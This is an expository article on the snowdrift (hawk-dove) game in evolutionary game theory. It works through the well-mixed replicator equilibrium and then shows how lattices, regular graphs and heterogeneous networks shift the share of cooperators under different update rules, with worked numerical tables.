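# How networks change the balance of cooperators and defectors in the snowdrift game

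## The snowdrift game and its equilibrium in a well-mixed population

In the snowdrift game, two players face a job that benefits both and that either could do alone. Each would rather leave the work to the other, but would do it alone rather than have nobody do it. Biologists usually call the game hawk-dove, and economists and political scientists call it chicken. In evolutionary game theory, many players meet in pairs, and those with higher payoffs have more offspring or more imitators. In a large, well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the snowdrift game leads to a stable mixture of cooperators, who do the work, and defectors, who leave it to others. Animals, microbes and people mostly interact with a limited set of neighbours, and such a network can raise or lower the proportion of cooperators. The well-mixed equilibrium is the baseline for measuring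 that change, and it can be calculated exactly with a few lines of algebra.

### Two drivers and four payoffs

In the story behind the name, as Hauert tells it in *Cooperation in structured populations* (2004), a blizzard traps two drivers on either side of a snowdrift. Each can get out and shovel (cooperate) or stay in the car and hope the other driver shovels (defect). Getting home is worth b to each driver, and clearing the drift takes c in labour, with b > c > 0. If both shovel, they split the labour. If only one shovels, that driver does all of it and the other gets home without doing any work. If neither shovels, neither gets home.

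| Own move, other's move | Symbol | Payoff | With b = 3, c = 2 | Scaled payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | R | b − c/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cooperate, defect | S | b − c | 1 | 1 − r |
| Defect, cooperate | T | b | 3 | 1 + r |
| Defect, defect | P | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing every payoff by b − c/2 gives the scaled column, which has one parameter, the cost ratio r = c/(2b − c). This ratio is the cost of the work divided by the net benefit of sharing it. It runs from 0, when the work has no cost, to 1, when its cost equals the benefit of getting home. If c rises above b but stays below 2b, shovelling alone becomes worse than staying stuck, and the game becomes the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does. Many studies keep R = 1 and P = 0 but let S and T vary separately. This gives a larger family of games, in which the scaled game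 is the line S + T = 2.

Because T > R > S > P, each player's best move is the opposite of the other's. A driver saves c/2 by staying in the car if the other shovels, but gains b − c, which is positive, by shovelling if the other stays in the car. Hauert gives a bacterial example in *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*. Some *Staphylococci* secrete an enzyme that destroys penicillin, which also protects their neighbours. A cell surrounded by producers does better if it doesn't use its own resources to make the enzyme, while a cell with no producers nearby needs to make it itself.

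The hawk-dove game has the same structure as the snowdrift game. Two animals contest a resource worth v. Two doves share it and get v/2 each. A dove that meets a hawk retreats with nothing, and the hawk gets v. Two hawks fight until one is injured and loses i, which is larger than v, so each gets (v − i)/2 on average. Doves are the cooperators. Adding (i − v)/2 to every payoff raises the hawk-hawk payoff to zero and produces a snowdrift game with b = (v + i)/2 and c = v, hence r = v/i. Hauert prints r = 2v/(v + i) in equivalent symbols, apparently by mistake, since his own b and c yield v/i. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other. Swerving is cooperation, driving straight on is defection, and P is the payoff from a crash.

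Adding a constant to all payoffs makes no difference as long as everyone plays the same number of games. When players sum their payoffs over different numbers of neighbours, a positive constant favours those with more neighbours, as Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez note in *Evolutionary game theory* (2009). Two versions of the game that differ only by a constant can therefore behave differently on such networks.

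### The mixture and its stability

If two drivers could agree on roles, one could shovel while the other waited. Members of a large population who meet at random have no roles to agree on, so the equilibrium is a mixture of cooperation and defection. The biologist John Maynard Smith interpreted this mixture as the shares of the population that play each strategy.

Let x be the fraction of cooperators. In a well-mixed population every player meets a cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 − x, so the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors are

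f_C = xR + (1 − x)S and f_D = xT + (1 − x)P.

The replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, sets the growth rate of a strategy equal to the difference between its average payoff and that of the whole population. The population average is x f_C + (1 − x) f_D. Subtracting it from f_C leaves (1 − x)(f_C − f_D), and the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

The mixture stops changing when one strategy is absent or when both earn the same. Setting f_C = f_D and solving for x gives

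x = (S − P)/(S − P + T − R).

With R = 1 and P = 0, the replicator equation predicts an equilibrium fraction of cooperators of S/(S + T − 1), which equals 1 − r when S = 1 − r and T = 1 + r. In the hawk-dove version, the equilibrium fraction of hawks is v/i.

In the scaled game, the payoff difference reduces to f_C − f_D = (1 − r) − x, where x is the share of cooperators. The equilibrium at x = 1 − r is stable because cooperators earn more than defectors and spread when x is below 1 − r, and earn less and decline when x is above it. Each strategy can also invade when it is rare, as Doebeli and Hauert stress in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (2005). A lone cooperator among defectors earns 1 − r against their 0, and a lone defector among cooperators earns 1 + r against their 1. More generally, *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation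 in the continuous snowdrift game* (2015) gives S > P and T > R as the condition for a stable mixture in any two-strategy game of this kind.

A small deviation from the equilibrium cooperator fraction 1 − r shrinks at the rate r(1 − r), which is 0.25 at r = 0.5 and only 0.09 at r = 0.9. When the work takes very little or very much effort (r near 0 or 1), the population returns to equilibrium slowly, and one strategy is already rare there.

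If b = 3 and c = 2, then r = 2/4 = 0.5. When a fraction x of the population cooperates, the average unscaled payoff is 1 + x for cooperators and 3x for defectors. When 10 percent of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 1.1 and defectors earn 0.3, so cooperation spreads. At 90 percent, cooperators earn 1.9 and defectors earn 2.7, so cooperation shrinks. The payoffs are equal at 50 percent, where both groups earn an average of 1.5.

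If everybody cooperated, everybody would earn 2, so the population settles at three quarters of what it could earn. In the scaled game, the average payoff at the mixture is 1 − r² for any r, compared with 1 under full cooperation. Two drivers have the same joint payoff whether one or both of them shovel, because the total cost of clearing the drift is the same. All the loss comes from pairs in which both stay in the car, which make up r² of all meetings when a fraction r of the population defects. So the snowdrift game is still a social dilemma, though a milder one than the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperators die out entirely under the replicator equation.

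### Networks

Roca and colleagues list the equation's assumptions: the population is infinite, players meet at random or play everyone, no mutations occur, and strategies grow in proportion to payoff differences. A network violates the second assumption.

In a network of five players, A to E, A is linked to each of the other four, and B is also linked to C. A player's degree, written k, is its number of neighbours, so A has degree 4, B and C have degree 2, and D and E have degree 1. The average degree is 2. If the same players are linked in a ring instead, the network still has five links and an average degree of 2, but every player has exactly two neighbours. The two networks differ in degree heterogeneity, the spread of degrees across players. It is zero in the ring and large in the first network, where A is a hub, a player with far more neighbours than the average.

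Clustering measures how often two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other. B's two neighbours, A and C, share a line, so B's clustering is 1. A's four neighbours form six possible pairs, of which only B and C share a line, so A's clustering is 1/6. In the ring, every player's clustering is zero.

The networks that researchers study are larger versions of these drawings, and Szabó and Fáth (2007) survey the main ones in *Evolutionary games on graphs*. On a square lattice, each player plays its four nearest neighbours, or eight if diagonals count. The four-neighbour lattice has no clustering. On the eight-neighbour lattice, 12 of the 28 possible pairs of a player's neighbours are themselves neighbours, a clustering of 3/7. A random regular graph also gives every player the same number of neighbours, but the links are drawn at random, so short loops, including triangles, are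 very rare in a large network. Comparing it with a lattice of the same degree helps separate the effect of clustering from the effect of having few neighbours.

In a scale-free network, the fraction of players with degree k falls as a power of k, typically with an exponent between 2 and 3, so most players have few links and a few hubs have very many. The best-known way to build one is the Barabási-Albert model. Players join one at a time, and each newcomer links to a fixed number of existing players, choosing them with probability proportional to their current degree, so early arrivals become hubs. The resulting exponent is 3, and clustering fades as the network grows, so these networks are convenient for studying hubs without much clustering.

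### Update rules

A model specifies a network, which determines who plays whom, and an update rule, by which players revise their strategies. The update rules below are common in the literature. In these rules, "fitness" usually means a fixed baseline plus a multiple of the payoff. Under weak selection, this multiple is so small that payoffs only slightly affect who is copied.

| Rule | One update | Can a lower-earning strategy spread? |
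|---|---|---|
| Replicator rule (proportional imitation) | A player picks a random neighbour and, if that neighbour earned more, copies it with probability proportional to the payoff difference | No |
| Pairwise comparison (Fermi) | A player picks a random neighbour and copies it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the neighbour's payoff minus the player's own | Yes, less often as β grows |
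| Death-birth | A random player dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness | Yes |
| Birth-death | A player reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness in the whole population, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour | Yes |
| Imitation | A random player either keeps its strategy or takes a neighbour's, with odds proportional to the fitness of each, its own included | Yes |
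| Copying the best neighbour | A player copies the highest earner among its neighbours if that neighbour earned more than it did | No |
| Best reply | A player works out which strategy would earn more against its neighbours' current moves and adopts it, with some fixed probability | Yes, even one that no neighbour plays |

Names for update rules vary between papers. Death-birth, birth-death and imitation are used here as *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games* defines them. Roca and colleagues use "death-birth" for a rule that also lets the player keep its own strategy; the table lists that rule as imitation. EvoLudo, Hauert's collection of online tutorials, describes a variant of the replicator rule in which all neighbours compete at once for a player's place, each weighted in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the player's.

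### The baseline for measuring a network's effect

On a complete network, where everyone is everyone else's neighbour, the population is well mixed and the replicator rule reproduces the replicator equation. When cooperators earn more, their number rises by one if the revising player is a defector (probability 1 − x), the neighbour it picks is a cooperator (probability x), and it then copies that neighbour (probability (f_C − f_D)/Φ, where Φ is a constant large enough to keep this below 1). The expected change in the number of cooperators per update is therefore x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)/Φ. When defectors earn more, the same reasoning with the roles swapped gives the same expression, which is now negative. Apart from Φ, which only sets the speed, this is the right-hand side of the replicator equation.

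Only chance remains, and its effect shrinks as the population grows. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, proved this for a rule similar to the replicator rule, in which players sometimes copy a lower earner but the probability of copying is still linear in the payoff difference. The random term in their equation shrinks as one over the square root of the population size. They also treated the Moran process, which is birth-death updating in a well-mixed population. Its equation divides the payoff difference by the average fitness, which changes the speed but not the resting points. Under the Fermi rule, the population also comes to rest where f_C = f_D.

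In a large well-mixed population, most of these rules lead to the same cooperator fraction, 1 − r. Copying the best neighbour is an exception if all players revise at once, because everyone sees the same top earner and the mixture disappears after one step. On other networks the outcome depends on the rule, and the same lattice can yield quite different mixtures. Roca and colleagues therefore argue that, strictly speaking, only the replicator rule isolates the effect of the network. Moving from a complete network to a lattice under that rule changes only who meets whom. A model that puts the Fermi rule or best-neighbour copying on a lattice also drops the assumption of linear growth, so its result combines the effects of both changes. The argument seems right, but results under other rules are still useful if the shift, the long-run cooperator fraction on a network minus the replicator prediction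 for the same payoffs, is attributed to the network and the update rule together. If r = 0.5 and cooperators on some lattice hold at 40 percent, the shift is −0.1 for that lattice under that rule.

### What "equilibrium" means in a finite population

The replicator equation assumes an infinite population, in which the mixture of cooperators and defectors lasts forever. In a finite population, the number of cooperators fluctuates randomly around the equilibrium, and if players only copy one another, a strategy that disappears cannot return. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) point out in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* that one strategy is therefore certain to disappear eventually, even in a game where the replicator equation predicts coexistence, though this can take arbitrarily long.

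Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, calculated how the time until one strategy takes over grows with population size under the Moran process. When one strategy is the better choice against both, a single mutant that takes over a population of N players does so in on the order of N ln N updates. When the game favours coexistence, the time grows exponentially with N, so a large population stays mixed in practice. Roca and colleagues give an example with 100 players and the payoffs R = 1, S = 0.2, T = 1.8 and P = 0.01, for which the replicator equation predicts 19 percent cooperators. If players meet many others between updates, the population stays near that level for an extremely long time. It then ends in full defection, unless it started very close to full cooperation.

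"Equilibrium" in a finite population is the level around which the population fluctuates, and researchers estimate it by averaging late in a simulation. Roca and colleagues run 10,000 players for 10,000 time steps, with each player revising its strategy once per step on average, then average the cooperator fraction over the last 1,000 steps and over 100 runs. This method works as long as the expected time to extinction far exceeds the length of the run. That condition is likely to hold in large well-mixed populations with intermediate r, but it is less certain on scale-free networks, where Assaf and Mobilia found in *Metastability and anomalous fixation in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* (2012) that one strategy can die out much sooner. If a run on such a network ends without cooperators, the network may have reduced their equilibrium share to zero, or chance may have eliminated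 them even though that share was small but positive.

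## Mathematical theory for networks with equal degrees

On a network, players copy their neighbours, so players with the same strategy end up next to each other. Cooperators then meet more cooperators than defectors do, whereas in the replicator equation both meet a cooperator with the same probability, x. To predict the mixture on a network, a theory has to track who is next to whom as well as how many cooperators there are. When every player has the same degree k and payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom, a short calculation gives a formula for the shift in the cooperator fraction. The formula depends heavily on the update rule. For the same payoffs on the same network, one rule lowers the cooperator fraction from 0.30 to 0.10 and another raises it to 0.66.

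### Pair approximation

A complete description of a network of N players would have to follow 2^N possible arrangements of strategies. Pair approximation follows two numbers instead: x, the fraction of cooperators, and q(C|C), the probability that a random neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates. The matching probability for a defector's neighbour, q(C|D), comes from these two. When all players have the same degree, a random neighbour of a random player cooperates with probability x, so

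x q(C|C) + (1 − x) q(C|D) = x.

The method ignores all correlations beyond pairs. It assumes that once the strategy of a player's neighbour is known, the strategies of that neighbour's other neighbours don't help predict the player's own. This is reasonable on a tree, where the only path between two players two links apart runs through the player in the middle. In a triangle, those two players are also directly linked, so the assumption fails.

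Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, combined pair approximation with weak selection. In their model a player's fitness is 1 − w plus w times its accumulated payoff, and w is close to zero. Which neighbour a player copies is therefore almost random. Payoffs bias this choice only slightly, so the overall fraction x changes systematically at a rate proportional to w. Every copying event also rearranges neighbourhoods, at a rate that does not depend on w, so clusters of like players form and reach a statistical balance while x has barely moved. This separation of time scales makes it possible to calculate q(C|C) as if x were fixed, then use the result to work out how x changes.

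The first step needs only a count of links between unlike players. When a defector copies a cooperating neighbour, it has on average 1 + (k − 1)q(C|D) links to cooperators before the change. These were its unlike links. After the change its unlike links are those to defectors, on average (k − 1)(1 − q(C|D)). When a cooperator copies a defecting neighbour, its unlike links go from 1 + (k − 1)(1 − q(C|C)) to (k − 1)q(C|C). Without selection both events are equally frequent, and the number of unlike links stops changing when their effects cancel. That happens when

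q(C|C) − q(C|D) = 1/(k − 1).

Together with the equation for x, this gives q(C|C) = [(k − 2)x + 1]/(k − 1) and q(C|D) = (k − 2)x/(k − 1). With four neighbours and 30 percent cooperators, a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability 0.53 and a defector's neighbour with probability 0.20.

These expressions mean that, if we set aside one of a player's neighbours, on average one of the other k − 1 shares the player's strategy because of local copying, and the remaining k − 2 resemble random members of the population. Broom and Křivan (2020), in *Two-strategy games with time constraints on regular graphs*, explain that this happens biologically because a living individual has a fair chance of being next to its parent or its offspring.

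### The changed payoff matrix

Pairwise comparison is the easiest rule for the second step. Under it, x changes only when a cooperator and a defector who are neighbours compare payoffs. Each of them has the other as one neighbour, one further neighbour of its own kind, and k − 2 neighbours who resemble random members of the population. Their average accumulated payoffs are therefore

- cooperator: S + R + (k − 2) f_C
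- defector: T + P + (k − 2) f_D

where f_C and f_D are the average payoffs in a well-mixed population. The mixture stops changing when these two sums are equal, or

f_C − f_D + Δ = 0, with Δ = (R + S − T − P)/(k − 2).

A well-mixed population would come to rest at the same point if S were larger by Δ and T smaller by Δ. Ohtsuki and Nowak showed that this holds for the whole course of the dynamics, and for death-birth and imitation updating too, with a different Δ for each rule. They call the result the replicator equation on graphs. A game on a network of equal degree behaves like a well-mixed game with these payoffs:

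| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | R | S + Δ |
| Defector | T − Δ | P |

With R = 1 and P = 0, the equilibrium fraction of cooperators is (S + Δ)/(S + T − 1), because Δ cancels in the denominator. In the scaled snowdrift game the denominator is 1 and the equilibrium is

x = 1 − r + Δ.

So the shift equals Δ as long as 1 − r + Δ stays between 0 and 1. If it exceeds 1, defectors die out and the shift is only r. If it is negative, cooperators die out and the shift is −(1 − r).

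| Update rule | Δ in the scaled game | Δ at k = 4, r = 0.7 | Cooperators (replicator prediction 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison, birth-death | (1 − 2r)/(k − 2) | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Death-birth | (k + 1 − 2r)/((k + 1)(k − 2)) | +0.36 | 0.66 |
| Imitation | (k + 3 − 6r)/((k + 3)(k − 2)) | +0.20 | 0.50 |

Compared with the table, the review by Roca and colleagues swaps the labels of the death-birth and imitation formulas. The table's formulas reproduce the thresholds in Ohtsuki and Nowak's original paper, and *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (2018) gives the same death-birth formula.

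The payoffs explain the first row. At r = 0.7, R = 1, S = 0.3, T = 1.7 and P = 0. If the population is at the replicator prediction of 30 percent cooperators, a random partner gives either strategy an average payoff of 0.51, so the two random neighbours favour neither. The other two neighbours give a cooperator S + R = 1.3 and a defector T + P = 1.7. Defectors therefore get a payoff 0.4 higher, and cooperation declines. As cooperators become rarer, random partners give a cooperator a higher average payoff than a defector. At 10 percent cooperators, this advantage is 0.2 per random neighbour, or 0.4 for both, which offsets the defectors' advantage and stops the decline.

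### Competing with the players one helps

In that contest, the defector's payoff includes the 1.7 it earns from the cooperator it is competing with, while the cooperator gets only 0.3 from the same meeting. Birth-death updating leads to the same contest, because a cooperator's offspring can replace a defector, or a defector's offspring a cooperator, only if the two are neighbours. The two rules therefore share a formula.

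Under death-birth updating, the players who compete for an empty place are two links apart. On a network without triangles they do not play each other, so a cooperator still helps others but no longer directly helps its rival. Each competitor has played the player who died, and its other neighbours are, on average, one player of its own kind and k − 2 players who resemble random members of the population.

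In the example with k = 4, r = 0.7 and 30 percent cooperators, the random neighbours again cancel out. The neighbour of its own kind adds 1 to the cooperator's payoff and 0 to the defector's. The player who died was a cooperator with probability [(k − 2)x + 1]/k = 0.4, so it added an average of 0.58 to the cooperating competitor's payoff and 0.68 to the defecting one's. The cooperator's payoff is therefore 0.9 higher, and cooperators spread until they make up 66 percent of the population.

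Imitation combines both kinds of contest because the player revising its strategy also competes with its neighbours. Among pairs of competitors with different strategies, contests between two neighbours outnumber those between the revising player and a neighbour by k to 2 on average. With four neighbours (k = 4), the ratio is two to one, and the result is 0.50, between the other two results.

In *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024) found the same distinction for games with any number of strategies and players. A strategy spreads under pairwise comparison if its players earn more than their direct neighbours, and under death-birth updating if they earn more than players two links away.

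Ohtsuki and Nowak describe the difference using two terms in Δ. Assortativeness, R − P, is the advantage cooperators get from meeting their own kind, and spite, S − T, is a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's when the two meet. In the scaled game these are 1 and −2r. Pairwise comparison and birth-death updating weight them equally, which gives 1 − 2r. Death-birth updating weights assortativeness k + 1 times as heavily as spite, and imitation weights them in the ratio k + 3 to 3. With four neighbours, the weight of spite relative to assortativeness is 1 under pairwise comparison, 3/7 under imitation and 1/5 under death-birth updating.

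Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, isolated the harm from helping a rival by removing the network altogether. In their modified well-mixed population, each player has k partners, of whom k − 1 are random and one is the player with whom it will compare payoffs. No clusters can form. The equilibrium falls from 1 − r to

1 − r(k + 1)/(k − 1),

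and cooperators die out once r exceeds (k − 1)/(k + 1), which is 0.6 for k = 4. At r = 0.7, then, playing one's rival is by itself enough to eliminate cooperators, and the clustering of like players on the network brings them back to 10 percent.

Hauert and Miękisz conclude from this that whether spatial structure raises or lowers cooperation depends on the baseline. Structure lowers cooperation at large r compared with the ordinary replicator prediction, but always raises it compared with a well-mixed population in which competitors also play each other. The formula for pairwise comparison supports this conclusion. When both equilibria lie between 0 and 1, the network equilibrium exceeds their modified baseline by (k − 1 − 2r)/((k − 1)(k − 2)), which is positive for every r below 1 and every k of at least 3. Their baseline is better for measuring the effect of clustering, but less suited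 to measuring the whole effect of moving a population onto a network, because competitors playing each other is part of that effect under pairwise comparison.

Biologists have no general reason to prefer one order of birth and death. In *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013) point out that births and deaths do not strictly alternate in natural populations, and that modellers impose such an order for convenience. They find it troubling that whether cooperation succeeds should depend on this order, and propose a mixture of the two rules. The rules differ even more in their effects in the prisoner's dilemma than in the snowdrift game. If cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, selection favours cooperation under death-birth updating when b/c exceeds k, but never under birth-death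 updating.

### When the shift is upward and when a strategy disappears

Ohtsuki and Nowak state their snowdrift game results in terms of b/c instead of r. Since b/c = (1 + r)/(2r), r = 0.5 corresponds to b/c = 1.5, and the example with r = 0.7 corresponds to b/c of about 1.21.

| | Pairwise comparison, birth-death | Death-birth | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift is upward if | b/c > 3/2 | always | always |
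| Defectors disappear if b/c exceeds | (k + 1)/2 | (k² + 1)/(2k + 2) | (k² + 2k + 3)/(2k + 6) |
| The same at k = 4 | 2.5 (r below 0.25) | 1.7 (r below 0.42) | 1.93 (r below 0.35) |
| Cooperators disappear if b/c is below | (2k − 1)/(2k − 2) | never | never |
| The same at k = 4 | 1.17 (r above 0.75) | – | – |

The threshold of 3/2 does not depend on the number of neighbours. It marks the point where R + S = T + P, and in the scaled game that is also where the replicator equation predicts equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. Under pairwise comparison and birth-death updating, the network therefore favours whichever strategy would have been in the majority anyway. Rearranging the formula gives

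x − 1/2 = (1/2 − r) × k/(k − 2),

so the network stretches the distance from one half by the factor k/(k − 2). With four neighbours it doubles that distance. A predicted mixture of 30 percent cooperators becomes 10 percent, one of 70 percent becomes 90 percent, and an even mixture stays where it is.

This result made sense of a surprising finding from 2004, when Hauert and Doebeli reported from simulations that spatial structure often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game. Ohtsuki and Nowak note that the birth-death result agrees with the simulations in direction, but that the numbers can't be compared because the simulations did not use weak selection.

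Under death-birth and imitation updating, the shift is upward for every r. Under imitation with k = 3, the shift is 1 − r, which is very small when the cost of the work is close to its benefit. Broom and Křivan found a similar contrast in a hawk-dove game whose contests take time. The number of neighbours had only a small effect under birth-death updating but a large one under death-birth updating.

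As k grows, random neighbours make up more and more of each player's surroundings, and the shift vanishes. For large k it is roughly (1 − 2r)/k under pairwise comparison and birth-death updating, and roughly 1/k under the other two rules. At r = 0.7, where the replicator prediction is 0.30, the formulas give these cooperator fractions:

| Neighbours (k) | Pairwise comparison, birth-death | Death-birth | Imitation |
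|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The choice of rule determines whether the population has no cooperators or almost no defectors when each individual has three neighbours, but it changes the proportion of cooperators by only seven or eight percentage points when each has twenty.

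When S and T vary separately, the shift is Δ/(S + T − 1) instead of Δ. Its direction is the same, because S + T exceeds 1 in every snowdrift game with R = 1 and P = 0, but its size can differ substantially. With S = 0.15 and T = 1.35, the replicator equation predicts 30 percent cooperators, just as it does in the scaled game with S = 0.3 and T = 1.7. Pairwise comparison on a network with k = 4 gives 10 percent in both games. Death-birth updating gives 66 percent in the scaled game but full cooperation in the other, where the benefit cooperators get from each other is larger relative to what either strategy gains by being rare. The replicator prediction alone determines the shift under pairwise comparison, but not under death-birth updating.

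### Conditions for the formulas

The two-step calculation assumes weak selection in a large population. The selection strength w must be small enough that neighbourhoods settle before x changes much. In a finite population of size N, w must also be large enough for payoffs to outweigh chance, and *Evolutionary stability on graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2008) gives the condition that Nw be much larger than 1. If Nw is smaller than that, the population mostly drifts until one strategy takes over by chance.

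Chen (2020), in *The replicator equation in stochastic spatial evolutionary games*, proved that under death-birth updating the strategy fractions converge to a replicator equation of this form when w is much larger than 1/N and much smaller than 1. The proof does not assume that the network resembles a tree. But the equation's coefficients are limits of a random process on the network, and Chen does not recover the explicit formulas in k for general payoffs. For the prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator loses c to give b, the proof yields the familiar threshold b/c = k on large random regular graphs.

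The theory does not cover stronger selection. Ohtsuki and Nowak expected their equation to remain a good approximation there, but did not prove it. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, note that a version of pair approximation exists for strong selection, but that it is not exact and has no comparably short formulas. They also review coalescent theory, a newer and exact approach that traces players' strategies back to common ancestors. It applies to finite networks with triangles, but it also requires weak selection. It is usually used to determine whether a single cooperator has a better than 1/N chance of taking over the population, which is a poor substitute for finding the share of cooperators in a lasting mixture.

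The formulas apply only to networks with more than two neighbours per player, because they all divide by k − 2. On a ring, where k = 2, the calculation for pairwise comparison includes no random neighbours. A cooperator at the edge of a cluster earns R + S and the defector next to it earns T + P, whatever the value of x. In the scaled game these payoffs are 2 − r and 1 + r, so cooperators advance when r is below one half and retreat when it is above. The advantage of being rare, which stabilises the mixture in a well-mixed population, is therefore absent. Ohtsuki and Nowak treat rings separately.

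Ohtsuki and Nowak tested their predictions in 2008 with 10,000 players and w = 0.01. They placed 100 mutants at random in a population that otherwise played a single strategy, and counted the mutants after each player had had an average of five chances to update. They repeated this 10,000 times for each set of payoffs. One of their two families of games was an anti-coordination game, like the snowdrift game, over most of the range they tested.

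On random regular graphs with three to six neighbours, the mutants began to spread at nearly the payoffs that the theory predicted. On lattices, accuracy depended on the length of the shortest loop. The predictions were very good with three neighbours, where the shortest loop has six links, and fairly good on the square lattice, where it has four. They failed on the lattice with six neighbours, which is full of triangles. These tests show whether a rare strategy can spread, and therefore at which payoffs one strategy disappears, but they do not measure how common each strategy is at the payoffs in between, where both persist.

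Takiguchi and Hasegawa (2026), in *Analytical Framework for the Approximate Master Equation*, checked the theory against a more detailed one that sorts players by strategy and exact number of cooperating neighbours. For pairwise comparison under weak selection, the more detailed theory gave the same equation as pair approximation. Their simulations on a random regular graph of 100,000 players with four neighbours each closely matched this equation.

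However, the simulated game was a prisoner's dilemma with S + T = R + P. In such a game the advantage of one strategy does not depend on how common it is, so cooperators and defectors do not settle into a mixture, and the simulations could not test a predicted level of cooperation. In the snowdrift game, that level depends on how much the number of cooperating neighbours varies from player to player. Takiguchi and Hasegawa need an additional approximation for this variation, though without selection it is nearly indistinguishable from the full solution of their more detailed theory. Hauert and Miękisz simulated the snowdrift game with weak selection and four neighbours, and found fewer cooperators than 1 − r at high r, as the pairwise comparison formula predicts.

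The square lattice is a borderline case for pair approximation. It has no triangles, and the 2008 tests came out fairly well on it, but its many four-link loops violate the method's assumptions. Chen's theorem gives no prediction about where the mixture settles on a two-dimensional lattice with its edges joined, because the conditions of the proof force the selection term to zero. The eight-neighbour lattice has many triangles, so it is even less like a tree.

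## Mathematical theory for networks with unequal degrees

The formulas for equal degrees assume that a random neighbour of a random player cooperates with probability x, the fraction of cooperators in the population. This assumption fails when some players have more neighbours than others. A hub is a neighbour of many players, so if the hubs cooperate, the fraction of cooperators among most players' neighbours is higher than x. Under weak selection, weighting the fraction of cooperators by degree solves much of this problem and leads to a few formulas for the mixture of cooperators and defectors. There are far fewer theoretical results for strong selection.

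### Weighting players by degree

In the five-player network from the first section, A has four neighbours, B and C have two each, and D and E have one each. If only A cooperates, x is 0.2, but four of the ten link ends belong to a cooperator. The degree-weighted fraction of cooperators is

ω = Σ k n_k x_k / μ₁,

where n_k is the share of players with degree k, x_k is the fraction of those players who cooperate, and μ₁ is the average degree. With A as the only cooperator, ω = 0.4. With D as the only cooperator, x is still 0.2 but ω is 0.1.

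The plain fraction x can also change systematically when payoffs have no effect. Under death-birth updating with A as the only cooperator, D and E can only copy A, B and C copy A half the time, and A can only copy a defector. One update raises the expected number of cooperators from 1 to 1.4, while the expected value of ω stays at 0.4. A systematic change in ω therefore indicates selection. Without selection, the starting value of ω is also the probability that cooperation eventually takes over, which is 40 percent if A is the only initial cooperator and 10 percent if D is.

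The correct weight depends on the update rule:

| Update rule | Weight of a player with k neighbours | Chance that A's strategy takes over without selection | The same for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth, pairwise comparison | k | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Imitation | k + 1 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Random link, one end copies the other | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Birth-death | 1/k | 0.08 | 0.31 |

Under birth-death updating, hubs are at a disadvantage because the offspring of many neighbours can replace them. With weak selection added, however, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013) found in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* that a single cooperator is more likely to take over the population if it has more neighbours.

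Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014) point out in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* that players on a network with two-way links can all play equally often only if they all have the same number of neighbours. If each of the five players starts one game with a random neighbour, A plays four games on average and D plays 1.25. When payoffs accumulate, a hub can therefore earn more than other players, as well as being copied more often.

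### Communities with one degree each

Daniele Cassese's *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* keeps most of the equal-degree theory by dividing the network into large communities. All members of a community have the same degree, which is at least three, and only a few links join different communities. Each community contributes the Δ from the equal-degree formula for its own degree, weighted by its share of the players, P_k:

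dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D + Σ P_k Δ_k).

In the scaled game, the fraction of cooperators settles at 1 − r + Σ P_k Δ_k, or at 1 if this sum exceeds 1. Under death-birth updating, Δ_k falls steeply at low degrees and then flattens, so the average of Δ over unequal degrees is larger than Δ at the average degree. Cassese concludes that degree heterogeneity favours cooperation.

The paper's hawk-dove example has communities with degrees 3, 4 and 7, a prize b and an injury cost c. The well-mixed level is 5/8 doves, so r = b/c = 3/8. The figure caption gives c/b = 3/8 instead, apparently by mistake, since the prize would then exceed the cost of injury and the game would no longer be hawk-dove. The caption also reverses the inequality for full cooperation, and puts the minimum at a network of degree 5, which should be 7. With these corrections, the equation gives the following levels under death-birth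 updating:

| Communities | Σ P_k Δ_k + 5/8 | Predicted fraction of doves |
|---|---|---|
| All degree 3 | 1.44 | 1 |
| All degree 4 | 1.05 | 1 |
| All degree 7 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 20% degree 3, 80% degree 7 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 50% degree 3, 50% degree 7 | 1.12 | 1 |

In a network with only degrees 3 and 7, hawks disappear once about 31 percent of players have degree 3.

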